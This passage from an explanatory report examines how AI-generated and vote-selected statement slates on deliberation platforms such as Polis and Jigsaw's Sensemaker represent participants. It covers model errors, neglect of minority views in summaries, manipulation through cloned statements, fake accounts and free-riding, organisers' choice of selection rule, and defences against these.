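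The pilot also didn't compare new text with participants' own words, the comparison that matters most to an organiser choosing between them. Everyone in the first sample had summarised their view in three sentences, but the second sample never rated a slate of five of those summaries. The result therefore shows that a model can write statements people recognise as their own view, but not that writing statements works better than selecting them.

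### When the model makes mistakes

Real models predict ratings and write statements imperfectly, and Boehmer and colleagues calculated how much these errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and the statements it writes win at least a share γ of the support that the best possible statement would. A group must then be 1/γ times the usual size to be covered by the guarantee, and its members can be up to 2β points worse off than they should be. If γ is 0.8 and β is 1, groups must be 25% larger and their members can lose up to two points. The error β counts twice because the model may overrate the statement it assigns to someone and underrate the one that person would have preferred.

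These limits depend on the largest prediction error, not the average. Predictions in the abortion pilot were off by 0.93 points on average, so some must have been off by more, and the formal guarantee would have been weak there.

The same researchers built a system called PROSE, which limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. A group with a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words and can use them for one detailed statement or several short ones. The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in an earlier Polis discussion in Bowling Green. PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets. For Bowling Green, its slate averaged 3.5 out of 6, compared with 3.1 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt.

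However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its scores are open to doubt. On reviews of an obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the reviews scored 3.15, higher than the 2.75 for one it wrote after reading them all. PROSE's slate scored 3.39. A language model can evidently invent a plausible range of opinions, and this scoring method may not distinguish an invented range from a real one.

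Boehmer and colleagues checked the scores against real votes from Polis. For 84% of the 51 people with enough votes, the average score was higher for statements they had approved than for ones they had rejected. This is an easier test than predicting 84% of votes, because it averages over five approved and five rejected statements per person. The scores used to build the slates passed the same test, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.13 across those 51 people. They take the low correlation as evidence that the evaluation was independent of the method, but it may also mean that both sets contain a lot of noise.

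New text can be repetitive too. PROSE's 14-statement slate on a contraceptive pill includes "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and the same sentence with "subside" in place of "settle down". The algorithm tends to add short statements for small groups first, which uses up the supporters that a longer, shared statement would have needed.

### Whose views a summary leaves out

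An organiser can also ask a model for a summary instead of using these procedures. In 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well 18 models did this, from families such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Language models' ratings agreed poorly with people's, so the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 human judgements and used it to score the summaries from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

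To find out how well the summaries represented people with minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 is about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale, which is as large as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models.

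The researchers then redefined minorities as people whose opinions had unusual content for their side or topic. Fewer than 10% belonged to both this minority and the earlier one, but the average gap was similar, at 0.03 to 0.04. The gap between randomly chosen groups of the same sizes was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result.

It is less clear whether this gap is bias. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most details, and a proportional one should give more space to common views. It may give a rare view only half a sentence, which can feel inadequate to the person who holds it, so even a good summary would show some gap. The study didn't score summaries by human writers or slates chosen by a voting rule, so it can't show that models neglect minorities more than those alternatives do.

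The same study's tests found that the order in which the model reads the opinions had no meaningful effect on its summaries, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that order matters. Order may matter more in long transcripts, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that summaries can represent speakers in a debate less well because of when they spoke. Shuffling the input and comparing several summaries is an easy precaution.

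### Google's Sensemaker

Jigsaw's software, which condensed the statements in Bowling Green in 2025, combines selection with writing. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a language model identifies the topics, sorts each statement into one or more of them, and summarises the statements and votes. Its *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* says the finished report is ready "within minutes".

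According to the project's README file, *sensemaking tools*, the software uses only the numbers of agree, disagree and pass votes to choose which statements show common ground or disagreement within each topic, which limits the language model's control over the report. The software ignores statements with fewer than 20 votes, so that two early agree votes aren't mistaken for broad support. The model then writes the text, with citations linking the summary to participants' statements. Anyone who has the votes can check the selection. The model can still influence it through the topics, because a statement competes only with others in the same topic. The vote minimum also puts late statements at a disadvantage.

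In a later series of discussions called We the People, Jigsaw also used AI to write the propositions. Participants answered in their own words and then voted on what AI had generated from their answers. The Napolitan Institute (2025), Jigsaw's partner, recruited five people from every congressional district for the first round. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions. This is encouraging, but without a second summary for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the result is due to the method. In the abortion pilot, the output of a single prompt also satisfied most people. Jigsaw describes its tools as a "proof of concept".

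### Representative or specific

Text that everyone can accept may be too vague to use. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, can propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposals. A voting rule then picks the winner.

For ten of these discussions, the researchers compared the website's winning statement with statements from nine other methods. Two language models, one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, judged whether each user's agent would prefer a statement to a baseline that a model had written from a single prompt. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table shows three of the ten methods.

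| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI judge) | Actionability (Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Single prompt (the baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single prompt asking for specifics | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible. The OpenAI judge's figures strongly support this, but in the Anthropic judge's figures, the specific statement was almost as popular as the agents' choice and far more useful. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on which model is the judge, and the test included no human users. The trade-off should be less severe for a slate than for a single consensus statement, since each statement on a slate needs to satisfy only some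 of the participants.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the experimental statements, and GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 served as judges. These models are among the newest in any of the studies here, but all three are small, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. Better models will probably make fewer errors in predicting people's views, but they won't remove the need to decide what a short text should leave out.

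### Participants' own words

A model can merge ten overlapping statements into one clear sentence, and De and colleagues found that GPT-4o's questions read better than the submitted ones even when their JR values were equal. But unlike a participant's statement, a new sentence has no author among the participants and no votes, so its support can only be predicted until people vote on it.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) accept that the Habermas Machine, the system of language models described earlier, found more common ground than human mediators did. But they consider it unsuitable for binding decisions, just as an accurate vote count would be if nobody could audit it. They want a published rule that any participant can rerun on public data. In their simulations, slates chosen by such a rule covered only about 3.5 percentage points less of the range of arguments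 than the best possible slate.

That small loss is less impressive than it sounds, because random slates covered about as much when every simulated participant gave reasons. The rule did better than random selection when some submissions contained no reasons. Human moderators can also be hard to audit, because they may not be able to reconstruct why they preferred one question to another. Participants can at least ask a moderator to explain a choice, but of the three selectors, only a voting rule produces a result that a sceptical participant can reproduce exactly.

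Citations like those in Sensemaker let a reader check whether a sentence in the summary is based on what people wrote. They don't reveal omissions, because a view left out of the summary has no citation. Finding omissions requires searching the submitted statements for a large group that the slate ignores, which the JR audit does whether the slate contains new text or selected statements.

Fish and colleagues propose a stricter check, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the model's slate alongside one another's statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements showed a violation of BJR. This returns the final decision to the participants, but they have to come back to vote, which few Polis participants do. An organiser who can't arrange a second vote would do better to print participants' own statements with their vote counts,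 and use the model's text only to introduce them.

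## How participants and organisers can manipulate the selection

Printing vote counts beside the selected statements helps readers only if the votes are genuine. Participants can distort a slate by submitting one idea several times, opening extra accounts or voting insincerely. Organisers can distort it more easily, because they choose the selection rule and control which statements people vote on.

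### Copies of a statement

Suppose a1, a2 and a3 in the twelve-person example are one demand in three wordings. If group A had submitted only a1, the most-approved rule would have selected a1, b1 and x. Adding the other two wordings takes a minute and keeps b1 and x off the slate.

Maximum coverage, which represents as many participants as possible, selects a1, b1 and c1 with or without the copies, because a2 and a3 represent nobody new. Proportional approval voting falls in between. It selects a1, b1 and x when there is one a-statement, and a1, a2 and b1 when there are three, so the copies gain group A a second place but not a third.

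Bridging rules are as vulnerable to reworded duplicates as the most-approved rule, since they also score each statement separately. If someone submits two rewordings of x and the same four people approve them, the three versions share the top score and fill the slate. Eight of the twelve participants then approve none of the selected statements.

Voting theorists call such copies clones. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) defines two candidates as clones if every voter approves both or neither, and notes that perfect clones are rare. Real copies attract slightly different supporters. In elections where voters rank the candidates, *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that rules immune to perfect clones can fail when the copies are only similar. Maximum coverage is less vulnerable because it credits a near-copy only for people who approve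 nothing else on the slate.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the same problem in the training of language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm learns a score for each answer. The algorithm is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. The standard algorithm lacks this property, so Procaccia and colleagues propose a version that achieves it by giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

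Merging the copies into one statement that keeps all its supporters is safer for a mediator than adopting that remedy unchanged. The most-approved slate would then be the merged statement, b1 and x. Dividing the six approvals of each a-statement by three would instead leave each with two, level with c1 and behind b1 and x, although half the participants support the demand. Opponents could then push a popular statement down the ranking by submitting copies of it.

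Most duplicate statements are probably innocent. Small and colleagues report that Polis participants become more likely to repeat one another as the number of statements grows. They suggest showing participants similar statements as they type, so they can vote on one of those instead. Even innocent duplicates leave fewer votes for other statements. The Taiwanese discussion about Uber collected about 243 votes per statement. With 100 more duplicates and the same total number of votes, the average would have fallen to about 161.

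### Extra accounts

Justified representation (JR) depends on the size of a group, so a group can gain a place by inflating its numbers. Suppose a group with *g* real members opens *f* fake accounts that vote as its members do. The group now has *g* + *f* accounts out of *n* + *f*, and JR protects it if:

*g* + *f* ≥ (*n* + *f*)/*k*, which rearranges to *f* ≥ (*n* − *kg*)/(*k* − 1)

For group C, with two members, this gives (12 − 6)/2 = 3 fake accounts. Its five accounts then meet the new threshold of 15/3 = 5. Group B has only four members, so it loses its protection. GreedyCC, the procedure that serves large unrepresented groups first, would select a1 and c1. If it filled the last place by total approvals, it would add a2 or a3, and group C would have gained group B's place by adding three fake accounts.

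The group can consist entirely of fake accounts. With 1,000 real participants and ten places, 112 fake accounts are enough to secure a place for a statement that nobody else supports.

The most-approved rule can be harder to attack with fake accounts. If the least popular statement on the slate has 600 approvals, an attacker needs 601 fake accounts to replace it with an invented one. Maximum coverage best resists copied statements, but it is one of the easiest rules to manipulate with fake accounts. In the example, three fake accounts that approve only a new statement would displace c1, because the new statement adds three people and c1 adds two.

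Where participants state their own group, as on Remesh, people can also manipulate bridging rules by opening fake accounts and claiming to belong to other groups. Suppose supporters of the a-statements open one fake account in group B and another in group C, and use both to approve a1, a2 and a3. The lowest approval rate for these statements rises from zero to 20%, above the 17% for x, so the a-statements fill the slate and look like common ground.

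Polis infers the groups from the votes instead. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, calls it "clone proof" because it doesn't rely on headcounts. This is partly right, because Polis's bridging score, group-informed consensus, uses the rate of agreement within each group. The scores would barely change if every member of one group opened a second account and the groups stayed the same.

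Adding accounts can change the groups because every account's votes influence the map and the group centres. Enough accounts voting alike can move a centre or form a new group, and an account can join an existing group by voting as its members do. The method that Small and colleagues describe does not prevent this.

*Safe Voting* (2020) notes that research on rules that fake accounts cannot affect, which would be the ideal defence, has mainly produced impossibility results. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a way around these results that requires more than a simple majority to change the status quo, and still lets genuine voters make changes when up to a third of the accounts are fake. This suits a yes-or-no decision, but there is no status quo to keep when selecting a slate.

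### Blocking a statement

A bridging rule lets a small group veto a statement. Statement x is the only one with support in every group, but if participant 11 withdraws their approval of it, nobody in group C approves it and its lowest approval rate in any group falls from 1/6 to 0. Its group-informed consensus score falls from 0.0625 to 0.031, just below the 0.036 of each a-statement, so the slate selected by that score changes from x, a1, a2 to a1, a2, a3.

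The smallest group is the easiest to manipulate because each vote has more weight there. In a discussion with 1,000 participants, 50 fake accounts could join a group of 50 and halve its approval rate for any statement.

The best evidence on such attacks comes from Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature, which also uses a bridging rule. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran its open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. A minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. When about 12% of raters, even without coordinating, marked down every note they considered helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

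The algorithm has a filter that ignores people whose ratings keep conflicting with the final decisions. The filter worked when there were few bad raters, but once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the decisions enough that their ratings no longer stood out. The exact percentages depend on how Truong and colleagues simulated the raters. The algorithm also withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in realistic tests with only honest raters, so manipulation worsened an existing weakness.

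Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found what may be the first documented political case. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from 84 tweets by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. An unusually high share of the notes disappeared, although some survived. Other people were rating the same notes, so it's unclear how many would have stayed up without the five accounts.

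The opposite attack fakes agreement. Coordinated accounts first build different voting records, so that the algorithm treats them as people who disagree, and then all support the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this on X's data in *Gaming Consensus*. Of the notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7% could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings.

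That figure applies to the core of the algorithm. X has other safeguards, including one that detects groups of accounts that rate together. The researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes, have since added protections against this attack. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so even honest raters may not have the effect they intend.

Polis may be harder to manipulate than Community Notes, because it chooses which statement to show next, while Community Notes users choose which notes to rate. But a Polis discussion has far fewer statements, and a determined participant can often vote on all of them. There is no well-documented attack on Polis, which could mean that nobody has tried or that attacks have gone unnoticed. In *Gaming Polis*, the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that there are several ways to manipulate a discussion, calls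 many of them "trivial to detect", and withholds the details to avoid helping attackers.

### Hiding an approval

Participants can also gain by voting insincerely from a single genuine account. The usual method is free-riding, which means withholding approval from a statement they support because it will be selected anyway. Under a proportional rule, participants have less influence over the remaining places once a statement they approved is selected, so withholding approval preserves their influence.

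*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with five voters and three places. Everyone approves *p* and *q*, the first three voters also approve *r*, and the last two also approve *s*. Proportional approval voting selects *p*, *q* and *r*, with 8.5 points against 8.17 for *p*, *q* and *s*. If the fifth voter claims to approve only *s*, then *p*, *q* and *s* win with 7.33 points against 7. The fifth voter now gets all three of the candidates they actually approve, instead of two.

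Maximum coverage creates an even stronger incentive, since a participant's second statement adds nothing to the score. Suppose participants 7 and 8 in the twelve-person example hide their approval of b1 and report only x. The slate a1, b1, c1 then appears to represent ten people and a1, b1, x appears to represent eleven, so x replaces c1. The new slate includes both statements that participants 7 and 8 like but none that participant 12 likes.

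Free-riding can also backfire. If participant 7 alone hides b1 under proportional approval voting, the winning slate changes from a1, a2, b1 to a1, a2, x. Participant 7 loses one approved statement and gains another, while participants 9 and 10 lose the only selected statement they approved. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023), which studies voters facing several decisions at once, therefore defines free-riding without assuming that the voter benefits.

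### Peters's theorem

Could a better rule be proportional and also remove the incentive to free-ride? Peters proves that it can't, under certain conditions. The slate must have at least three places, there must be more statements than places, and *n* must be divisible by *k*. No rule that always returns exactly one slate can then satisfy all of the following:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two participants approve either exactly the same statements or none in common. If at least *n*/*k* participants approve one statement and nothing else, that statement is on the slate.
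- **Strategyproofness.** Nobody can gain an extra approved statement, while keeping all those they would have had anyway, by leaving approved statements off their ballot.
- **Weak efficiency.** The slate contains no statement with zero approvals if at least *k* statements have some support.

These requirements are very weak. The proportionality condition is weaker than JR, and the strategyproofness condition applies only to people who hide approvals. Peters added weak efficiency in 2020 to close a gap in an earlier proof.

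The smallest case has three participants, four statements and three places on the slate. A computer search showed that no rule works for this case, and Peters extracted a proof that a person can check. Participant 1 approves *d* and *e*, participant 2 only *f*, and participant 3 only *g*. Since *n*/*k* = 1, both *f* and *g* must be on the slate, and the last place goes to *d* or *e*. Suppose it goes to *d*.

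The proof then changes one ballot at a time, and at each step the conditions leave only one possible slate. Eventually the votes match the original ones except that participant 3 now approves *d* as well as *g*. The slate must then be *d*, *e*, *f*, so participant 3 gets only *d*. But by not approving *d*, participant 3 can restore the original votes and get both *d* and *g*. This violates strategyproofness, so no such rule exists.

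The requirement that *n* be divisible by *k* matters, because the computer found rules that satisfy the conditions in some small cases where it isn't. But Peters also proves a version without this requirement, using a stricter form of proportionality. If more than *n*/(*k* + 1) participants approve one statement and no others, that statement must be selected. This version applies whenever *n* is at least *k*², so for a slate of ten it covers discussions with 100 or more participants.

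The theorem also holds for rules that seek variety instead of proportionality, as long as they give each party at least one place when participants divide into no more than *k* separate parties. Maximum coverage is one such rule.

The most-approved rule is strategyproof because hiding an approval can only hurt a statement the participant likes, but it fails proportionality. The strategyproofness theorem also assumes a fixed list of statements and voters, so it does not cover manipulation by adding copies of statements. This rule is among the most vulnerable to such copying.

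Voting rules differ in how often they give voters a reason to misreport their approvals. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports that Lackner and Skowron measured how often at least one voter had such a reason. They found that rules closer to picking the most-approved options were less open to manipulation than proportional rules.

### How much a free-rider has to know

A participant who hides an approval takes a risk unless they know how others are voting. In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) calculate how many other ballots someone must know before this free-riding becomes safe, meaning that it might help and can't hurt, whatever the remaining ballots contain. Under proportional approval voting, knowing *n*/*k* ballots, rounded up, can be enough. Someone who knows no more than *n*/(*k* + 1) −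 1 ballots, rounded down, can never free-ride safely.

The analysis of the Uber discussion included 1,238 participants. With a slate of five, knowing 248 ballots can be enough for a free-rider, while 205 is too few. With a slate of ten, 124 can be enough. A longer slate protects smaller minorities, but it also reduces how much a free-rider needs to know.

Sinay and Gonen propose a compromise that gives a participant's *j*th approved statement *d*/(*j* + *d* − 1) points instead of 1/*j*. When *d* = 1, this is proportional approval voting, and as *d* grows it approaches the most-approved rule. With *d* = 2 and a slate of five, a participant in the Uber discussion would have no safe opportunity to manipulate even if they knew 308 ballots. But the guarantee of representation would cover only groups of at least 496 participants, rather than 248, which makes this a poor choice for a mediator who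 wants to protect minorities.

Free-riding is probably a minor threat in most online deliberations. People on Polis and Remesh judge statements one at a time, and few know which selection rule the mediator will use. An organised campaign is the exception, because it can find out how hundreds of its members have voted. Polis can show participants the most popular statements while voting is open, so free-riders can see which ones are likely to be selected without their vote. Mediators can turn this display off, but then participants can't see where people agree.

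### Fake comments and AI-written ones

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

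The broadband industry's campaign produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. It hired marketing companies to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of these companies invented the responses, according to the passages of the attorney general's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Money wasn't essential, since one college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

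On a platform with voting, a fake comment has little effect until other accounts approve it. Methods that work from text alone lack this protection. In Stanford's JR audit of questions for expert panels, for example, somebody who submitted the same question 30 times would look like 30 people. A language model asked to summarise submissions could be misled in the same way.

Language models also make fake submissions harder to spot, since each one can be worded differently. There is still little evidence that this is happening in deliberations. OW2's *Protecting participatory democracy from AI with AI* (2025) describes a talk by maintainers of Decidim, an open-source participation platform, who reported "subtle AI-generated spam" and were developing AI tools to catch it. Spam usually advertises something, so this doesn't show that anyone was trying to influence a decision.

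Coordinated political activity is better documented in news comments than on deliberation platforms. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate* reports that European public broadcasters found bot networks and political campaigns when they examined at least 17.5 million comments posted on their Instagram and Facebook accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. Deliberation platforms are smaller targets, but they become more attractive when a government promises to act on the result.

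### Defences and what they cost

Identity checks are the most direct defence against extra accounts, but they exclude people without the right documents and deter those who are afraid to be identified, which would be a serious loss in a dialogue about a war. Even small obstacles can reduce participation. Open Source Politics, an organisation that works with Decidim, says in *An accessible captcha for Decidim* that a faster sign-up process raised participation, but that bots then began creating accounts to advertise scams. Decidim has since added a captcha, a test meant to tell people from bots. This may stop simple bots, but it won't stop a campaign that pays people to sign up.

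An organiser can instead invite a sample of the public, as Stanford does for its deliberative polls. This stops anyone from adding 112 accounts from outside, but it also shuts out people without an invitation and gives the organiser control over who takes part. Real participants can also coordinate more easily in a smaller group. With 100 people and ten places, ten who agree to approve the same statement can claim a place under JR.

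Limiting how many statements each person can submit is a simple defence against flooding. Deville warns in *Detect the use of spam-bots and ban non compliant users* that Decidim is easy to abuse if administrators set no such limit. However, a limit also restricts people who have several useful things to say, and someone with several accounts can evade it.

Software can look for copies by comparing the text of statements or their supporters, but both methods make mistakes. Opposite opinions can share nearly all their words, and separate demands can have identical supporters. A person should therefore check each merger, and the participants who wrote the statements should have a chance to object.

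Detecting coordinated accounts is harder still, because real supporters of a cause also vote alike. Collins and Popken (2019) reported that after a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, users of pro-Trump forums urged one another to vote for low-polling candidates in online polls. These could all have been real people who each voted once. The Computational Democracy Project does not consider mass participation by one camp to be gaming, and calls it "extremely valuable" because organisers may know less about that camp than they think. That is a good reason to keep the votes when the aim is to learn what different groups believe, but a weaker one when organisers will present a most-approved slate as the view of the public.

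If the mediator can't tell whether a group of accounts is campaigning legitimately or conspiring to manipulate the result, the fairest course is to calculate the slate with and without those accounts and publish both versions. The mediator could also report how many votes it would take to change each place on the slate, which would warn readers about fragile results without excluding anyone. In the twelve-person example, JR protects group B only as long as all four members approve b1.

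### What the organiser controls

An organiser can get a slate that suits them by choosing the selection rule, without changing any votes. Four defensible rules each produce a different slate from the twelve participants' votes, and each slate could suit a different purpose.

| What the organiser wants | Rule that delivers it | Slate |
|---|---|---|
| To show only group A's demands | Most-approved rule | a1, a2, a3 |
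| To start with common ground and omit b1 and c1 | Group-informed consensus | x, a1, a2 |
| To include group B but not group C | Proportional approval voting | a1, a2, b1 |
| To include every group but omit the shared statement | Maximum coverage | a1, b1, c1 |

Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the votes can therefore choose the result, and can defend the choice because published research supports each of these rules. Hafid and colleagues note that platforms typically don't make such choices transparent to participants, who would have no way of knowing that another rule had given a different result.

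The length of the slate is a second means of control. With *k* = 2, a group needs six members for a place under JR, so group B loses its claim. GreedyCC would then select two a-statements if it filled the second place by total approvals. With *k* = 6, the threshold falls to two and group C gains a claim, although a slate of six would include every statement in this example anyway. In general, a group of *s* people has a claim once *k* is at least *n*/*s*. A group of 200 in the Uber discussion would need a slate of at least seven statements. An organiser who wanted to leave the group out could limit the slate to six and justify the limit by claiming that nobody reads more.

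Group definitions determine who has a veto under a bridging rule. The lowest approval rate for x falls to zero when participant 11 withdraws their approval, but only because group C counts as a separate group. If the organiser merges groups B and C, two of the merged group's six members still approve x, and its lowest rate across groups returns to 17%. Merging a small group with a larger one can prevent a few people from blocking a compromise, but it can also hide a minority's objections.

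Technical thresholds have similar effects. In the Uber discussion, with a slate of five, the JR threshold is 248 people if *n* excludes the participants Polis dropped for casting fewer than seven votes, and about 400 if it includes them. An organiser choosing among four selection rules, three slate lengths, two ways to define groups and two voting thresholds has 48 combinations to try.

### Before anyone votes

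No selection rule can pick a statement that never reached the voters. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, followed the Uber discussion day by day to see how its organisers influenced it. The opening prompt asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng suggest that this yes-or-no question may have encouraged a division into two camps. In the recalculated results, Polis found four opinion groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third.

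A moderator wrote the first ten statements, including one that Uber drivers should be covered by insurance. Insurance later became the best-known point of agreement. Participants were free to reject the idea, so its origin doesn't make the agreement false, but they didn't discover this common ground entirely on their own.

The moderator also removed and rewrote statements. Four deleted ones argued that Uber was breaking the law or criticised the government for failing to stop it. Moats and Tseng think they may have been deleted because they were too long. A shorter statement, probably by the moderator, then said that the government should suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not need to express their opinions on the matter. It received more negative votes than any other statement. The original wording might have done better, but the deleted statements received too few votes to tell.

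Moderators have good reasons to remove long or confusing statements, and none of this proves bad intent. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" and that moderation can introduce bias. They have considered letting participants moderate instead, but this would give a hostile group another way to suppress opinions. The problem extends beyond Polis. *Online participation*, which draws on forty interviews and compares four platforms, concludes that most remain forms of consultation, partly because control from the top limits citizens' power.

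### Fixing the rule in advance

The obvious remedy is for the organiser to choose the rule before voting starts and publish it. To be effective, the announcement has to cover everything that could change the slate:

- the rule, the length of the slate and the method of breaking ties
- the definition of any groups
- the minimum number of votes for a participant or statement to count
- the treatment of missing votes, copies and suspicious accounts.

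The organiser should also release the votes, with names removed, so that others can repeat the calculation. If the votes could identify people even without names, an independent auditor could check the calculation instead.

Committing to a rule in advance would prevent an organiser from trying 48 combinations and keeping the most convenient one, but it wouldn't stop an organiser who can predict the votes. If a survey has already shown that half the public supports one set of demands, an organiser who favours them can announce the most-approved rule in advance and be fairly sure of the outcome. A commitment is more credible if participants or an independent panel help to choose the rule, or if the organiser uses the same rule for every consultation.

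Publishing code and data also helps attackers. X publishes the Community Notes code and ratings, and Selvam and colleagues point out that anyone could use them to estimate where accounts and notes stand. But this openness also allowed them to find the weakness, and allowed Truong and colleagues to test the algorithm. Secrecy would be a weak defence for a deliberation, because attackers can submit copies and open extra accounts without knowing the code. A reasonable compromise is to publish the selection rule in full, keep some details of fraud detection private, and release the votes only after voting closes.

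A fixed rule may also work badly, for example if many copies arrive unexpectedly or the slate contains three versions of one demand. The organiser should then be able to depart from the rule, provided they publish the original slate beside the revised one in the report and explain the change.

Fixing the selection rule doesn't prevent manipulation through the prompt, the first statements or the moderator's deletions. To guard against that, the organiser can label the statements that moderators wrote and publish a log of every statement they rejected or reworded, with the reason. The log would have to leave out abusive or private material, but an independent reviewer could still examine that material. Moats and Tseng could reconstruct what happened in Taiwan only because they had daily records of the discussion.

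## How selection shapes the deliberation and its outcome

Selection changes a discussion even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Statements that people see early gather votes and influence what others write. Afterwards, officials use the slate to decide which subjects to take up, and they may never see the statements it leaves out.

### How visibility becomes votes

Suppose 1,000 people visit a platform and each votes on one of two statements. 60% of visitors would approve each statement. The platform lists the statement with more approvals first, and 80% of visitors vote on whichever comes first. A lucky early vote puts one statement ahead, and it finishes with about 480 approvals against 120 for the other.

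Comparing approval rates instead of totals corrects the error, because both statements have a rate of 60%. Rules that depend on the approval matrix, such as justified representation (JR), need more care. With five places on the slate, JR protects groups of at least 200 people. The second statement would have 600 supporters if everyone saw it, but software that treats a missing vote as disapproval counts only 120, so the group loses that protection.

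Approval rates can also mislead if people vote differently once they know what others think. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

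Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the worlds could differ only through chance and people following one another. Showing the download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by download count than when it scattered them across a grid. Still, the songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

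A single early vote can have a lasting effect. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on a news website whose users rate one another's comments. Of 101,281 new comments, some were chosen at random to receive one artificial up or down vote. An artificial up vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up and raised the final score by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct an artificial down vote, so its effect did not last. In the twelve-person example, b1 and x have four approvals each, so a 25% increase for either would break the tie.

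Besides the evidence on songs and comments, there is similar evidence on policy proposals from the British government's petitions website. *How Digital Design Shapes Political Participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) studied what happened when the site began listing trending petitions on its home page. Signatures shifted from petitions with less support to the most popular ones, though people didn't sign more petitions overall.

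The effect on votes is probably weaker on Polis and Remesh. Polis participants judge one statement at a time instead of choosing from a ranked list, and Remesh tells people what share of the group agrees with them only after they answer. But visibility can be unequal for other reasons, such as language. Engaged California, a state programme that consulted residents after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, published its information in eight languages but didn't translate participants' comments, according to Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*. A comment in Armenian could therefore win support only from people who read Armenian.

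### How visibility changes what people write

In Taiwan in 2015, the discussion page about Uber invited participants to click on "common opinions" to see which points people with different positions shared (vTaiwan, *UberX 自用車載客*). Audrey Tang believed that this kind of display changed the discussion. According to Tang's account, as summarised in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, people began by posting strong views for or against Uber. They then tried to write statements that would appeal to a wider audience, because they could see the statements with the highest approval first.

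Supporters of bridging rules hope to encourage this behaviour, but it also gives people less reason to write down a view that will never be widely popular, even if an official needs to hear it. Tang's explanation is hard to test because there was no second discussion without the display. The yes-or-no prompt and the moderator's early statements may have influenced people just as much.

A mediator who wants independent judgements can show statements in random order, hide vote totals until each person has voted, and show lists of popular statements only at the end. The difference between the grid and the ranked list in the music experiment suggests that random order would help. But participants then can't build on one another's most promising ideas while they are still writing. A mediator might therefore run an independent round first and publish a slate before the next round.

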